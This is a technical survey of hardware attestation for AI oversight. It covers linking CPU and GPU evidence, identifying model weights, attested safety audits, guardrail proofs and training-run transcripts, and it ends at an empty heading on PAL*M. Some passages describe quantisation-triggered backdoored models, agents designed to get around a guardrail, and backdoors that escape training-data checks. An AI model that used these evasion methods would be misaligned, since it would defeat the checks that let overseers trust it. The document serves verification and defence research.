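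A verifier cannot learn anything about the user's computer from the GPU's report unless the CPU's evidence is sound. An attacker therefore does not have to defeat both Intel's and NVIDIA's protections, even when the verifier receives an attestation from each company's hardware. *C8s* (2026), a design for running confidential workloads on clusters, accordingly treats the CPU as the "attestation trust anchor". Gu and colleagues likewise conclude that any compromise of the CVM undermines the GPU's protection, because the CVM holds the data before the GPU does and fully controls the GPU's configuration.

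Chuang and colleagues recommend addressing the problem on the CPU's side, by confirming that the machine is in a secure cloud or by accepting only listed CPUs. An owner could extend this to accelerators by keeping an inventory of which GPUs are installed in which server. The verifier could then detect a GPU that belongs elsewhere, although the owner would have to update the inventory after every repair.

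### Composite attestation

Composite attestation combines the evidence from the CPU and the GPU into one result. A careful version works as follows.

1. The verifier sends a nonce to the CVM.
2. The driver in the CVM opens an encrypted session with the GPU and requests a report containing the nonce or a value derived from it.
3. The CVM requests a quote from the CPU. It fills the report data field with a hash that covers the nonce and the GPU's report.
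4. The verifier checks the CPU's quote, including the measurements of the driver and of the program that collected the evidence.
5. The verifier checks the GPU's report against NVIDIA's reference values, and confirms that the nonces and the hash match.
6. The verifier signs one joint result. The relying party releases its data or keys only if every component has passed.

A shared nonce alone does not prevent splicing. The hash shows that software in the CVM chose this GPU report, but not that the GPU is attached to the CVM. The verifier has to infer the attachment from the software's measurements, because an approved driver requests the report from the GPU it shares session keys with, and an approved program passes on only that report. The link is therefore only as reliable as the software and the CPU that measures it.

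*Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) describes a network that uses this kind of nesting and calls it unified attestation. The GPU's report and some details of the machine go into the TDX quote's report data. Since the field holds only 64 bytes, the binding presumably has the form

report data = H(GPU report ∥ machine details)

The network also requires a CVM to send all later attestation requests from the same IP address. This makes it harder to move the CVM to another machine, but an IP address identifies a network location rather than a piece of hardware.

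The link must also hold after the initial check. NVIDIA describes attestation as typically a one-time event at startup, so it adds no delay to individual requests. But the host can later detach a GPU or assign it to another CVM. A replacement GPU would not have the old session's keys, so the driver would have to open a new session. The CVM's software must then withhold data until the replacement passes its own attestation.

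### Intel's service and the IETF draft

Intel Trust Authority is an online verifier for TDX machines that also handles NVIDIA GPUs. In the composite method that Intel (2026) describes, client software collects separate evidence from the CVM and from the GPU's driver. Intel's service verifies the TDX quote itself and forwards the GPU's evidence to NRAS. It then checks the certificate on NVIDIA's response, includes the response in its own result and signs that result. If NRAS is unavailable, the client receives no result. Intel also offers a local verifier that does not call NRAS for each attestation, but it still needs NVIDIA's reference values and revocation data.

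A joint signature from Intel shows that both pieces of evidence passed, but not that they came from one computer. Intel's architecture allows the server with the GPU to be "local or remote", as long as the GPU's driver runs on that server. Intel states that trust in the GPU depends on the CPU's TEE, which also manages the flow of data between the two. The relying party must therefore confirm from the CVM's measurements that honest software collected the GPU's evidence and will send the data to that GPU. Intel also supports attestation of the GPU alone, but warns that this is not a complete solution.

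Engineers from Microsoft, Intel and NVIDIA have proposed a common format for joint results for confidential virtual machines with NVIDIA GPUs on Microsoft's Azure cloud (Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues, 2026, *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)*). The proposal is an individual submission to the IETF, not a standard, and the May version was due to expire on 22 November 2026.

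A result in this format has separate sections for the TDX hardware, the virtual machine and each GPU. It can also include a temporary public key, which the relying party uses to encrypt secrets for the verified machine. Two of the fields guard directly against transplanted attestations:

- *ear_all_submods_bound* records whether all the components are "provably bound to each other". Its value can be true, false or unknown.
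- *ear_nvidia_purpose* records why the GPU was attested. A report made for a data centre's routine hardware checks should not pass as evidence about a GPU that a CVM is using.

The binding field is optional, and the draft gives verifiers no method for determining its value. Two verifiers could both write "true" after different checks. A regulator would need to know what its verifier compared, and should treat a missing value the same as "unknown".

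The draft also assumes that the set of GPUs stays the same after the CVM starts and that no GPU shares secrets with another. To keep the set fixed, the system must block the addition of a new GPU until there has been a new attestation. The joint result records the state of the machine when the evidence was collected and cannot show that either assumption still holds later, so honest software in the CVM has to enforce both.

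Kostal and colleagues intend the relying party to release secrets only if every component is trusted and bound to the others. In their sample result, the overall status is "affirming", even though the TDX section reports that the platform's security components are out of date and lists two Intel security advisories. Some of the GPU's measurements also have no matching reference values. The sample only illustrates the format, but it shows that a relying party with stricter requirements needs to check the details as well as the overall status.

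### A test on Google Cloud

In early 2025, CENSUS tested the whole chain on Google Cloud machines that were not yet generally available and that had Intel TDX processors and H100 GPUs. Intel's composite method did not work there because of compatibility problems, so CENSUS connected the two attestations itself.

1. The client sent a nonce to a server program in the CVM.
2. The server created a key pair and a certificate. It put the nonce and a hash of the certificate in the TDX quote's report data.
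3. The client checked the quote, the measurements, the nonce and the hash.
4. The client opened a TLS connection and confirmed that the server was using the same certificate.
5. The server generated another nonce, checked that the GPU was in confidential mode and ready for work, and attested it.
6. The client checked the GPU result and uploaded its workload through the same server.

The certificate links the two halves because only the attested server should have the certificate's private key. As with RA-TLS, the link fails if that key leaks. The client also relies on the server to choose a fresh nonce for the GPU and to query its own GPU rather than one elsewhere. This reliance is acceptable only if the client recognises the server program from its measurements.

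CENSUS could only partly confirm which software the hashes represented. It rebuilt a system image and exactly matched one of the TDX registers for later software, but did not precompute the register for platform configuration. It could reproduce the hash of Google's virtual firmware with a Google tool, but Google had not published the firmware's source code. Intel offered no way to rebuild its TDX module, the software that isolates the virtual machines, and compare the hash. A verifier therefore had to trust Google and Intel about what some of the approved hashes represented.

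After each restart, the CVM must put the GPU into a "ready" state before the GPU will accept work, but CENSUS found that the attestation report does not record this state. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) says the GPU releases its session keys only after attestation succeeds, but CENSUS and Gu and colleagues describe software in the CVM making the GPU ready. A remote verifier should therefore not assume that a working GPU has passed a check, since malicious software could skip it.

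CENSUS concluded that the basic attestation procedures worked as expected. It also found a bug in Intel's service and reported it to Intel. It advised clients to compare each result with the original quote, because otherwise they would be trusting the online service instead of the hardware. The compatibility finding may be out of date, because by June 2026 Intel said that its service supported GPU attestation on some clouds, which it did not name.

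### New standards for attaching devices

Newer standards move much of the work of linking a GPU to a CVM from the driver to the processor's security components. The TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP) governs how a CVM accepts a device and later releases it. SPDM authenticates the device, as it does now, and a third standard, Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE), encrypts traffic on PCIe, the connection between processor and GPU. Intel's implementation is TDX Connect, and AMD's is SEV-TIO.

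According to Gu and colleagues, the host first starts an SPDM exchange with a trusted component in the GPU. The TEE Security Manager, a trusted component on the processor's side, checks the GPU's identity and measurements and passes the evidence to the CVM. If the CVM accepts the GPU, the GPU can read and write the CVM's private memory directly. The processor's hardware controls which devices have this access, so the staging buffer is no longer needed.

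This would make the link inside the computer much stronger. An honest CVM could rely on the processor to connect it to the GPU it had accepted, and programmers would have fewer chances to leave data unprotected in transit. But it would not by itself close the gap that Chuang and colleagues exposed. A distant verifier would still learn about the processor's check of the GPU from evidence the processor signs, so someone with an extracted CPU attestation key could also sign a false account of the connection. To give the verifier independent evidence, the GPU would have to sign something that identifies the processor it is connected to.

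The standards are also not yet fully in use. NVIDIA says Hopper and Blackwell GPUs can join a TEE through either staging buffers or direct access using TDISP and IDE. But Gu and colleagues found in the release notes for NVIDIA's driver 590 that both generations still supported only staging buffers. Linux 6.19, released in February 2026, added initial support for PCIe encryption and device authentication, with more to follow. The IETF draft has a separate purpose value for TDISP, but the Blackwell GPU in its sample result uses a staging buffer. In the benchmark paper, published in August 2026, a verifier of a Blackwell system still checks a TDX quote together with a separate GPU report.

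### Systems with several GPUs

Large models often do not fit in one GPU's memory, so they are split across several GPUs that exchange data over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between GPUs. In an eight-GPU server, NVLink runs through switch chips, so the verifier needs evidence about the switches and the connections as well as the GPUs.

| Arrangement | GPUs in one CVM | Traffic between CPU and GPU | Traffic between GPUs |
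|---|---|---|---|
| Single-GPU mode | One | Encrypted | None |
| Protected PCIe on Hopper | Eight, with four switches | Encrypted | Not encrypted |
| Multi-GPU mode on Blackwell | Eight | Encrypted | Encrypted |

In single-GPU mode, NVIDIA allows at most one GPU per CVM. Protected PCIe assigns all eight GPUs and all four switches of a Hopper server to one CVM, and NVIDIA says that attestation then measures the configuration of the GPUs and switches. NVIDIA left out encryption between the GPUs to improve performance, so anyone able to tap those connections could read or alter the data even if every GPU and switch had passed attestation. Someone has to guard the inside of the server, so the result again depends on the owner of the building.

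Blackwell GPUs have dedicated hardware that encrypts NVLink traffic at close to full speed, according to a reply in *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum. The feature arrived later than the chips. One user reported that NVLink did not appear in a confidential virtual machine with eight GPUs, and NVIDIA promised support in a later release. Another post then confirmed that it worked on systems with eight B200s and driver 590.

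Intel's service accepts evidence from up to eight GPUs in one request and returns an overall verdict and separate results. In Intel's sample, each GPU has its own identifier, but all sign the same nonce. The identifiers let a verifier count the GPUs and spot duplicates. The shared nonce does not show that the GPUs are in one server, so the verifier again relies on the CVM to report only the GPUs assigned to it.

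The IETF draft fits these systems poorly because it assumes that GPUs do not share confidential data over NVLink, which they do when a model is split across eight GPUs. The draft's format can list all eight, but its guarantee that secrets stay within the verified machine would need a new argument, based on encrypted connections and attested switches. A model that spans several servers would need a joint result for each server and evidence that the servers were working on the same job.

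## Linking an attestation to model weights and their outputs

A confidential virtual machine with an attested GPU can run any model that fits in its memory. The GPU's report does not cover the weights, and the CPU's quote covers them only if software inside the TEE has hashed them. To know which model produced an answer, a verifier therefore needs a fixed identity for the model, evidence that the machine loaded that model's weights, and some reason to believe that the machine was still using them when it answered.

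### Giving a model an identity

A weight digest, which is a hash of the model's weight files, usually identifies the model. Large models come in many files, and hashing them all as one string is slow. *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposes hashing each layer separately and combining the results in a Merkle tree, where hashes are repeatedly hashed together in pairs until only one is left. This was an individual proposal to the IETF and expired in October 2026.

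A model's behaviour also depends on files that contain no weights, such as the tokenizer, which splits text into the tokens that the model reads. If someone swaps the tokenizer, a digest of the weights alone stays the same. OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) avoids this by covering the whole set of files. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) released version 1.0 of its signing software in April 2025, as Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025) announced in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*. The format followed in June. According to Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, the publisher's software hashes every file, lists the hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest:

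manifest = H(file 1), H(file 2), …, H(file n)

signature = Sign(publisher's key, manifest)

The signature is stored separately, so the publisher does not have to repackage the model. Changing any listed file makes the check fail for the whole set.

The user must also know whose key it is. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes how the training system can obtain a certificate tied to the identity of a developer or workload. The certificate lasts only long enough to sign one model. The signature and certificate go into a transparency log, where a company can notice if an insider has signed a model in its name.

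NVIDIA signs every model in its NGC catalogue this way, and its *Model Signature Verification* explains how users can check the files they download. OpenSSF's *What's in the SOSS?* (2026) reports that the format was expanding to datasets and agent workflows by July 2026.

A successful check confirms who published the files and that nobody has changed them since. It verifies the publisher's statement about the files, not a hardware-rooted statement about a machine. Customers of a remote AI service cannot use the check to find out which model the service runs, because they never see the files on the server.

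### Measuring the weights as they load

The TEE can measure the weights on the customer's behalf, but its initial measurement often leaves them out. Schnabl and colleagues found that an enclave can need several times as much memory as its starting image, so they send the model in after the enclave starts. The enclave's program, which the verifier recognises from its measurement, then hashes the weights and puts the digest in the report data.

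The program must use exactly the bytes it hashed. If it hashes a file on the host's disk and reads the file again later, the host can replace the file in between. *Laminator* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024) prevents this by hashing each file while copying it into the enclave's memory and then using that copy.

### How changes to a model affect its digest

A hypothetical safety filter has only two weights, w₁ and w₂. For one dangerous request, it computes the score 2w₁ − w₂ and refuses if the score is above 0.5. The letters in the table stand for hashes.

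| Version | Weights | Digest | Score | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.62 and 0.38 | A | 0.86 | Refuses |
| Fine-tuned (trained a little further) | 0.62 and 0.39 | B | 0.85 | Refuses |
| Quantised to one decimal place | 0.6 and 0.4 | C | 0.80 | Refuses |
| Merged (averaged) with a filter whose weights are 0.20 and 0.90 | 0.41 and 0.64 | D | 0.18 | Complies |

An attested pass for the original is tied to digest A, so formally it does not apply to any of the other three versions. The fine-tuned and quantised versions would also pass and the merged version would fail, but the digests cannot show this, because B is no closer to A than D is.

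The developer can either test every version of the model again or prove that one version came from another. Schnabl and colleagues use an attested quantisation step for the second approach, and argue that auditing the quantised model is then a valid approximation of auditing the full model.

Their measurements give this only modest support. They ran the same model at three levels of precision, outside the enclave, on 500 prompts from a toxicity test. It gave toxic replies to 10 prompts at 2 bits per weight, 12 at 4 bits and 11 at 8 bits. These differences could easily be due to chance, and 500 prompts are too few to reliably detect a change that affects one reply in a thousand. On MMLU, a general-knowledge test, the 4-bit version answered 56.2 percent of questions correctly and the 8-bit version 57.5 percent, counting only readable answers. The 2-bit version did worse, mainly because it gave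 more unreadable answers.

Deliberate manipulation is a greater concern. Sharif cites research on models that appear harmless at full precision but behave maliciously once quantised, with a success rate of 88.7 percent. Under the draft, the quantisation record would include each layer's rounding error, so that a verifier could reject unusually large errors. Small errors would not prove that the two versions behave alike, so a regulator that relies on a safety test should ask for a result on the exact digest in service.

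### Attested tests and model cards

Developers often publish a model card, a short document that describes a model's purpose, training and test scores. Readers have to trust the developer that the contents are accurate. The model-sharing platform Hugging Face can compute and sign some scores itself, but only if the developer gives it the model.

Laminator lets the developer prove a model's test score, such as its accuracy, while keeping the model private. Duddu and colleagues describe it as the first framework to produce verifiable model cards with hardware attestation.

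1. An enclave loads the model and the test set and hashes both.
2. It runs the test and writes the score and the two hashes into a fragment of a model card.
3. It puts a hash of the fragment in the report data of an SGX quote.
4. The verifier checks the quote, recognises the test program from its measurement, and confirms that this program may certify this kind of property.

The result has the form

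attestation = Sign("accuracy", H(model), H(test set), score)

The last step prevents, for example, a program approved for measuring accuracy from certifying fairness. The hash of the test set is useful only if someone the verifier trusts has vouched for a test set with that hash. Otherwise the developer could pick an easy test set.

A verifier can link attestations that contain the same model hash. If a second enclave attests that the model produced a certain output from a certain input, the verifier can conclude that the output came from a model with the attested accuracy. The attestations establish only that the computation took place, so if the test program contains a mistake, the enclave will attest a wrong score.

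Duddu and colleagues tried Laminator on six small classifiers with 12,290 to 14.7 million parameters, on an ordinary processor. Attesting a model's accuracy increased the running time by at most 0.35 percent, because obtaining a quote took about 25 milliseconds while the accuracy tests took between ten seconds and almost two hours. A single prediction takes far less time than these tests, so attesting each one separately increased the running time by 39 to 3,955 percent.

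In a faster variant, the enclave creates a signing key when it starts, obtains one quote for the public key, and signs each prediction in software. The overhead of this variant was 17 to 117 percent, according to the timings in the paper's table. The same table lists the overhead as 0.17 to 1.17 percent because it labels ratios as percentages. Most of the overhead came from hashing the model again for every prediction, which took 63 of the 68 extra milliseconds for the smaller image classifier. A service could hash its model once, at the start, but the verifier would then have to assume that the weights don't change afterwards.

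PAL*M, a later system from the same research group, extends attestations of this kind to large generative models on GPUs.

### Attestable Audits

The safety-test example comes from a prototype by Schnabl and colleagues, who designed their protocol for a developer and an auditor who do not trust each other. The developer encrypts the weights for the enclave and the auditor does the same with the test questions, so neither sees the other's data. The model and the test code run in a sandbox so they cannot interfere with the program that records the hashes. Every user session gets a new enclave with empty memory.

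The prototype was slower than a graphics processor mostly because it ran on an ordinary processor. Without the enclave, the same model on the same number of processor cores was only about 11 percent faster. The enclave did double the price, because it required renting a larger machine.

The tests also showed that the same digest can receive different scores. The same 4-bit model scored 51.4, 52.6 and 48.6 percent on MMLU in three setups. Schnabl and colleagues attribute the differences to random sampling of the words in the model's output. An attested score is the result of one run, so a developer whose model narrowly fails might pass by running the test again. A regulator can reduce this problem by fixing the number of runs and the sampling settings in advance and including both in the hash of the test.

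Anyone implementing the protocol should follow the paper's text, not its pseudocode. In the text, the attestation ties the score to the hashes of the model and the test. The pseudocode puts only the two hashes in the attestation and publishes the score separately, which would leave the verifier without proof of the score.

### Proof-of-Guardrail

Sometimes a user wants to know only whether a safety check ran. One such check is a guardrail, a program that screens an AI agent's inputs, outputs or actions and blocks those it classifies as unsafe. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers can prove that an answer passed through a particular guardrail without revealing how their agent works.

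An open-source program containing the guardrail starts in an enclave, and the hardware measures it. The developer then loads the private agent into the same enclave. All the agent's messages and actions have to pass through the measured program, which obtains a new attestation for each answer:

report data = H(user's message ∥ answer)

The user rebuilds the open-source program, compares its measurement with the one in the attestation, and checks the hash. The design also allows hashing only the answer, but then the user cannot tell which question the answer belongs to.

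Jin and colleagues tested the system with agents built on OpenClaw, an open-source agent program, in Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. Responses and guardrail checks took between 25 and 38 percent longer than outside an enclave. The paper gives an average of 34 percent, although its four measurements average 30 percent. Each attestation added about 100 milliseconds, and checking one took 5 milliseconds. The machine cost 18.5 times as much per hour as a typical machine that could run the agent without a TEE. Verification detected every simulated change to the guardrail's code, the attestation or the answer.

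The paper stresses that proof-of-guardrail "should not be interpreted or advertised as proof-of-safety", partly because guardrails make mistakes. Llama Guard 3, the content filter in the experiment, caught only 54 percent of the unsafe examples. A malicious developer can also study the open-source guardrail and design an agent to get around it. The hardware does not measure the agent, so a flaw in the measured program could let the agent bypass the guardrail altogether. Jin and colleagues suggest accepting only agents that consist of text instructions and contain no executable code.

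The proof also contains no weight digest. The agent used GPT-5.1 through an outside service, and the guardrail used Llama Guard through another. The attestation can show that the program contacted the right services over protected connections, but not which weights those services ran. If the company hosting Llama Guard replaced it with a weaker model, the guardrail program's measurement would not change.

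### What can change after the measurement

Even when a TEE has hashed the right weights, it may use different ones to generate an output. A flaw in a machine-learning library could let an attacker change the weights in memory or redirect the program to another model. Many services also use a router, a program that chooses a model for each request, often to save money on easy questions. *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield et al., 2026) cites studies in which attackers manipulated the router's choice without altering any model or code.

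The company running the service may have its own reasons to mislead. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) includes lying about the deployed model among the threats from deployers. Ansari assessed 20 ways to govern AI models in use and rated none adequate against a deployer with a state's resources.

Chantasantitam and colleagues use a system called EVOLVE to deal with changes inside the TEE. It provides a proof of execution, which is evidence that a requested operation ran and that nothing else wrote its output. Earlier systems of this type were mostly for microcontrollers and relied on hardware features that servers lack. EVOLVE produces the proof in software, inside a confidential virtual machine.

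1. Before deployment, a modified compiler rewrites the machine-learning program. Its indirect calls (jumps to an address that the program determines while running) and nearly all its writes to memory now go through a monitor.
2. When the virtual machine starts, the monitor is part of its firmware. The startup measurements cover the monitor, the rewritten program and the models built into it.
3. The verifier sends an input, a choice of model and a nonce.
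4. The monitor stores the input and authorises only the chosen model to write the output. If the models share library code, the monitor treats that code as part of the chosen model for the duration of the request.
5. As the model runs, the monitor checks each write and indirect call and records any violation.
6. When the model finishes, the monitor puts the input, the output, the record of violations and the nonce in report data and requests a quote.
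7. The verifier checks the quote, the measurements, the nonce and the record.

The record is an execution flag called EXEC, which consists of four smaller flags that only the monitor can write.

| Flag | Starting value | What changes it |
|---|---|---|
| Begin | 0 | Becomes 1 when the monitor starts a valid request |
| Finish | 0 | Becomes 1 when the chosen model returns its result |
| Memory | 1 | Becomes 0 if code writes to a protected area without permission |
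| Calls | 1 | Becomes 0 if an indirect call leads to a model that the verifier did not choose, or to a forbidden part of the monitor |

The verifier accepts the output only if all four are 1:

report data = (input, output, EXEC, nonce)

accept only if Begin = Finish = Memory = Calls = 1

If a router sends the request to a cheaper model and that model writes the output, the memory flag becomes 0. The quote is still genuine, but it contains evidence of the substitution.

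Chantasantitam and colleagues formally verified only the small functions that make the monitor's decisions, not the whole monitor. They also assume that the hardware is sound and that standard protections against code tampering are in place. The protected areas are the input, the output, the monitor and the flag. The paper's list of violations does not include changes to a model's weights, so confidence in the weights still depends on the measurement at startup and the ordinary memory protections.

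### The cost of EVOLVE and the distance to large models

The prototype ran on Intel TDX with 10 decision trees and 10 small neural networks. With EVOLVE, requests took on average 1.07 times as long as without it for decision trees and 2.13 times as long for neural networks. The worst case was 3.73 times as long. The largest delay was under 2 milliseconds.

Chantasantitam and colleagues also call the total overhead negligible, but that figure includes about three seconds for starting the virtual machine and loading the program. The per-request figures are the right ones for a service that starts once and answers many requests. They may overstate the slowdown, though, because they include only 0.02 milliseconds for producing the quote, which the paper traces to a single call to the TDX module. The signed TDX quotes that Rezabek and colleagues timed on Google Cloud took about 50 milliseconds.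 Adding 50 milliseconds to both sides of the comparison would bring the ratio close to 1.

Each monitored write takes about half a microsecond regardless of model size, so networks that do more computation between writes slow down less. The networks with the most computation took 1.19 to 1.31 times as long to run with monitoring, while some smaller ones took more than six times as long. On an ordinary processor, a larger model would not necessarily have a higher relative overhead.

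The tested models occupied between 1.7 kilobytes and 29 megabytes, far less than the models that most concern regulators. The eight-billion-parameter Llama model in Attestable Audits needs about 16 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, roughly 550 times as much as the largest tested model, and it is small by current standards.

GPUs are a bigger obstacle than size. EVOLVE's monitor cannot track what a GPU writes to its own memory, where nearly all of a large model's computation happens. NVIDIA's drivers also need an operating-system kernel, while the prototype runs its programs directly on the firmware. Sending a kernel's writes through the monitor would be slow, and because a kernel can rearrange memory, fixed boundaries would no longer keep the models apart. Chantasantitam and colleagues leave these problems to future work and suggest llama.cpp, which can run language models on ordinary processors,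 as a possible next step.

### Per-answer certificates

A proposal by Vinjam and Narukulla (2025), in *Separating Intelligence from Inference*, would give every answer its own certificate, signed by a TPM. It belongs to a broader plan to move AI models from data centres to personal computers and office workstations. For each answer, the software assembles a record of the following:

- the time
- hashes of the question and the answer
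- the hash of the model's weight manifest
- the device's identifier
- the level of quantisation
- the version of the software that ran the model

The TPM puts this record in a quote's field for caller-supplied data. The device then stores the certificate in a log whose entries are linked by hashes. An auditor makes five checks.

| Check | What it establishes | Does it tie the answer to the weights? |
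|---|---|---|
| 1. The TPM's certificates lead to its manufacturer | The TPM is genuine | No |
| 2. The quote's signature is valid | The attestation key signed this record | No |
| 3. The TPM's registers match approved values | The device started approved software | Only if that software hashes the weights it uses and fills in the record honestly |
| 4. The manifest hash matches the one the model's vendor published | The record names a real, published model | No |
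| 5. The hash of the answer matches the record | The text is the one in the record | No |

The fourth check does not link the attestation to the model that ran, because it only compares two copies of a public number. Any software can copy the published hash into a record while running a different model, and the TPM will sign the record without examining it. The third check provides the link only if the approved software measures the weights itself, uses them to produce the answer, and prevents other programs from requesting such quotes. Vinjam and Narukulla do not list these as requirements. Even if the software meets them, the registers describe how the device started, so the weights could still change after startup.

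The same proposal also deliberately changes the weights while the device is running, switching the model between 16, 8, 4 and 2 bits per weight to keep the device cool. The paper's indicative MMLU scores fall from 80.5 percent at 16 bits to 74.1 percent at 2 bits. Each version has its own digest, but the record contains one manifest hash and a label for the quantisation level. None of the five checks examines the label. The vendor could solve this by publishing a digest for every level, and the auditor could then check the digest for the level the device used.

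Two smaller omissions would be easy to fix. No check compares the hash of the question, so an auditor could accept a genuine answer to one question as the reply to another. The record also contains no nonce from the verifier, and its timestamp comes from the device's own clock.

The TPM may be too slow for a busy service. In Rezabek and colleagues' tests, a physical TPM took about 0.55 seconds per quote, which allows fewer than two answers per second. The larger workstation in the proposal would serve 50 to 200 people. Vinjam and Narukulla report no tests of the certificates.

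Sharif's draft avoids the delay by signing answers with an ordinary software key, much like the lower-overhead variant of Laminator. Each signature covers hashes of the answer and the weights, and can also cover a hash of the question. A separate deployment record ties the signing key to the weight digest and includes a hardware quote. The draft's verification steps check the signature on this record but not the quote inside it, so a verifier that follows only those steps is trusting the provider's claim about which weights the key belongs to. To obtain hardware evidence, the verifier must also check that the quote covers both the signing key and a weight digest that the measured software computed itself.

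## Linking an attestation to a training run

A weight digest identifies a model but does not show how the developer trained it. Many of the rules that attestation could support, such as a ban on certain data or a threshold for computation, apply to training. To check them, a verifier needs a record of the training and a reason to believe that the record belongs to this model. A training record is transplanted if the verifier accepts it as the history of a model that came from a different training run.

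Training changes a model's weights in many small steps. In each step, the program takes a batch of examples and calculates the gradient, which shows how a small change to each weight would affect the model's error. It then adjusts the weights to reduce the error:

new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient

The final weights depend on everything that went into these steps, so a complete record has to join six things.

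| Part of the run | What the verifier might wrongly accept without it |
|---|---|
| Starting weights | A short final stage as the whole of the training |
| Data | A permitted dataset as the only one the model learned from |
| Code | The declared training method in place of the one the developer used |
| Settings | Fewer steps, and so less computation, than the run involved |
| Hardware | A record that no machine computed, or that altered software produced |
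| Final weights | An honest history that belongs to another model |

### Proof-of-learning

The oldest methods rely on a transcript of the training run and need no special hardware. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini et al., 2021) proposes such a method so that the owner of a stolen model could prove they trained it, and so that a company could check the work of outside machines that did part of its training.

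The prover saves checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at intervals during the run, and notes which examples went into each batch. The verifier picks some pairs of successive checkpoints, repeats the steps between them and compares the results. Exact equality is too much to ask, because accelerators introduce small numerical differences that accumulate over a long run. Over a short segment the differences stay small, so in the version that later papers use, the verifier accepts a segment if

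distance between recomputed and recorded weights ÷ distance the weights moved < ε

where ε is the tolerance.

Jia and colleagues argued that forging such a transcript would take at least as much work as honest training, since their analysis showed that working backward from the final weights is no easier than training forward. But later research, summarised in *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026), found that a forger could produce a passing transcript with less work than training. This was possible because the verifier checked only a sample of the transcript and accepted results within a tolerance, while the prover could choose the starting weights and the order of the data. According to *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024), fully fixing the scheme depends on a better understanding of optimisation.

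Proof-of-learning was also designed to stop a different opponent, someone who wants to avoid the cost of training. A regulator is concerned with a developer that has broken a rule about data. That developer has already paid for the training and may be willing to spend more to hide what it did.

### Proof-of-training-data

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) addresses this harder case. Its transcript contains the training data, code, settings and checkpoints, and must meet two conditions. Faithfulness means that the checkpoints really came from training on the declared data. Uniqueness means that the prover cannot find a second dataset that would produce the same final weights through honest training.

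For uniqueness, they take two choices away from the prover. A random seed determines both the starting weights and the order of the data, and the seed depends on the dataset:

seed = H(H(d₁) ∥ H(d₂) ∥ … ∥ H(dₙ) ∥ r)

Here d₁ to dₙ are the training examples, and r is a short random number that lets the developer run several experiments on the same data. Changing one bit of any example changes the seed, which produces different starting weights and an unrelated ordering of the examples. A developer therefore cannot choose examples to suit weights it already knows.

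To check faithfulness, they use the fact that language models briefly remember what they have just seen. The loss is a measure of prediction error, and for an example d and a checkpoint W they define

memorisation(d, W) = average loss on held-out examples − loss on d

This value is normally highest at the checkpoint immediately after the model trained on d, and then declines. The verifier can test a small sample of examples from every segment and check whether the peaks appear where the transcript places them.

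The main experiments used GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, trained for 18,000 steps with a checkpoint every 1,000. Testing 1 percent of the data in each segment took about 1.3 percent as much computation as training, not counting any segments that the verifier retrained. The effect also appeared in published checkpoints of models with up to one billion parameters. It was stronger in larger models but seemed weaker near the end of training.

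One experiment simulated a splice, in which the transcript began with one training run and ended with another. The weights changed abruptly at the join, and the later checkpoints showed no memory of the data before it. Undeclared additions to the training data are much harder to find, because the verifier cannot test a model's memory of examples it doesn't know about. Retraining reveals them only if the verifier chooses an affected segment. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that a modest addition confined to a few segments would go undetected, as would small changes to the weights that insert a backdoor.

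The method also excludes reinforcement learning, in which the training data do not exist in advance. Many developers now use reinforcement learning after pretraining, so the transcript would end before the model was finished. The verifier must also have hardware that can approximately reproduce the run and access to the data and weights, which few companies would give an outside regulator.

### Transcripts in 2026

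The most developed recent proposal records every step as it happens. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, describe a program that runs beside the training and adds a signed entry to a chain after each update. Each entry contains:

- a fingerprint of the weights before and after the update
- a hash of the optimiser's state, the running averages that many training methods keep between steps
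- a hash of the batch of data

Each entry depends on the one before it, so nobody can remove or replace an entry without breaking the chain. The fingerprint is a hash of the weights projected onto a smaller set of directions, which is fast enough to compute at every step. The program replays a random sample of updates, 1 percent of them in the experiments, to confirm that the declared training function produced them. At that rate, replay alone would miss a single altered update 99 percent of the time, but if 500 updates were altered and the checks are independent, it would miss all of them less than 1 percent of the time.

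Liu and Sharma prove a separate bound for a transplanted record:

Pr(verifier accepts | no invalid updates, final model not in the record) ≤ ε₂

A flawless record of one run is unlikely to pass as the history of a model that does not appear in it. In attempts to alter a trained model while keeping its fingerprint the same, every change that meaningfully affected the model's output was still detectable.

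The tests covered language models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. Training the largest on two GPUs took at most 1.19 times as long and needed 1.11 times as much memory. The system also detected undeclared additions, which Choi and colleagues' memorisation tests missed in the same comparison.

The weak point is the key that signs the chain. The security proof assumes a cryptographically secure way to attest the recording program. The working version instead hides its keys in deliberately obscured software on the trainer's machine, and Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer cannot extract or imitate it. That assumption may be adequate for the public leaderboard they have built for researchers, but a regulator facing a well-funded developer would have reason to doubt it.

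SciCheck, the November 2026 system of Nguyen and colleagues, shows how the timing of checks matters. The trainer publishes a full plan of the run in advance and records a hash of its checkpoints after each pass through the data. Only then does a random draw decide which segments the verifier will recompute. If a share s of the segments is fabricated and the verifier checks k of them,

chance of detection ≥ 1 − (1 − s)^k

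If a tenth of the segments is fabricated, checking 29 segments at random gives a 95 percent chance of catching at least one fabrication, provided the selection stays secret until the trainer has committed to the whole run. SciCheck also compares statistics of the gradients with those of a reference run, but fabricated runs that reused genuine statistics looked as normal as honest ones, and only recomputation exposed them. The models tested had at most 500,000 parameters, and verification took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computation as one retraining, mostly because the verifier has to train a reference model.

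### How PAL\*M attests a training step

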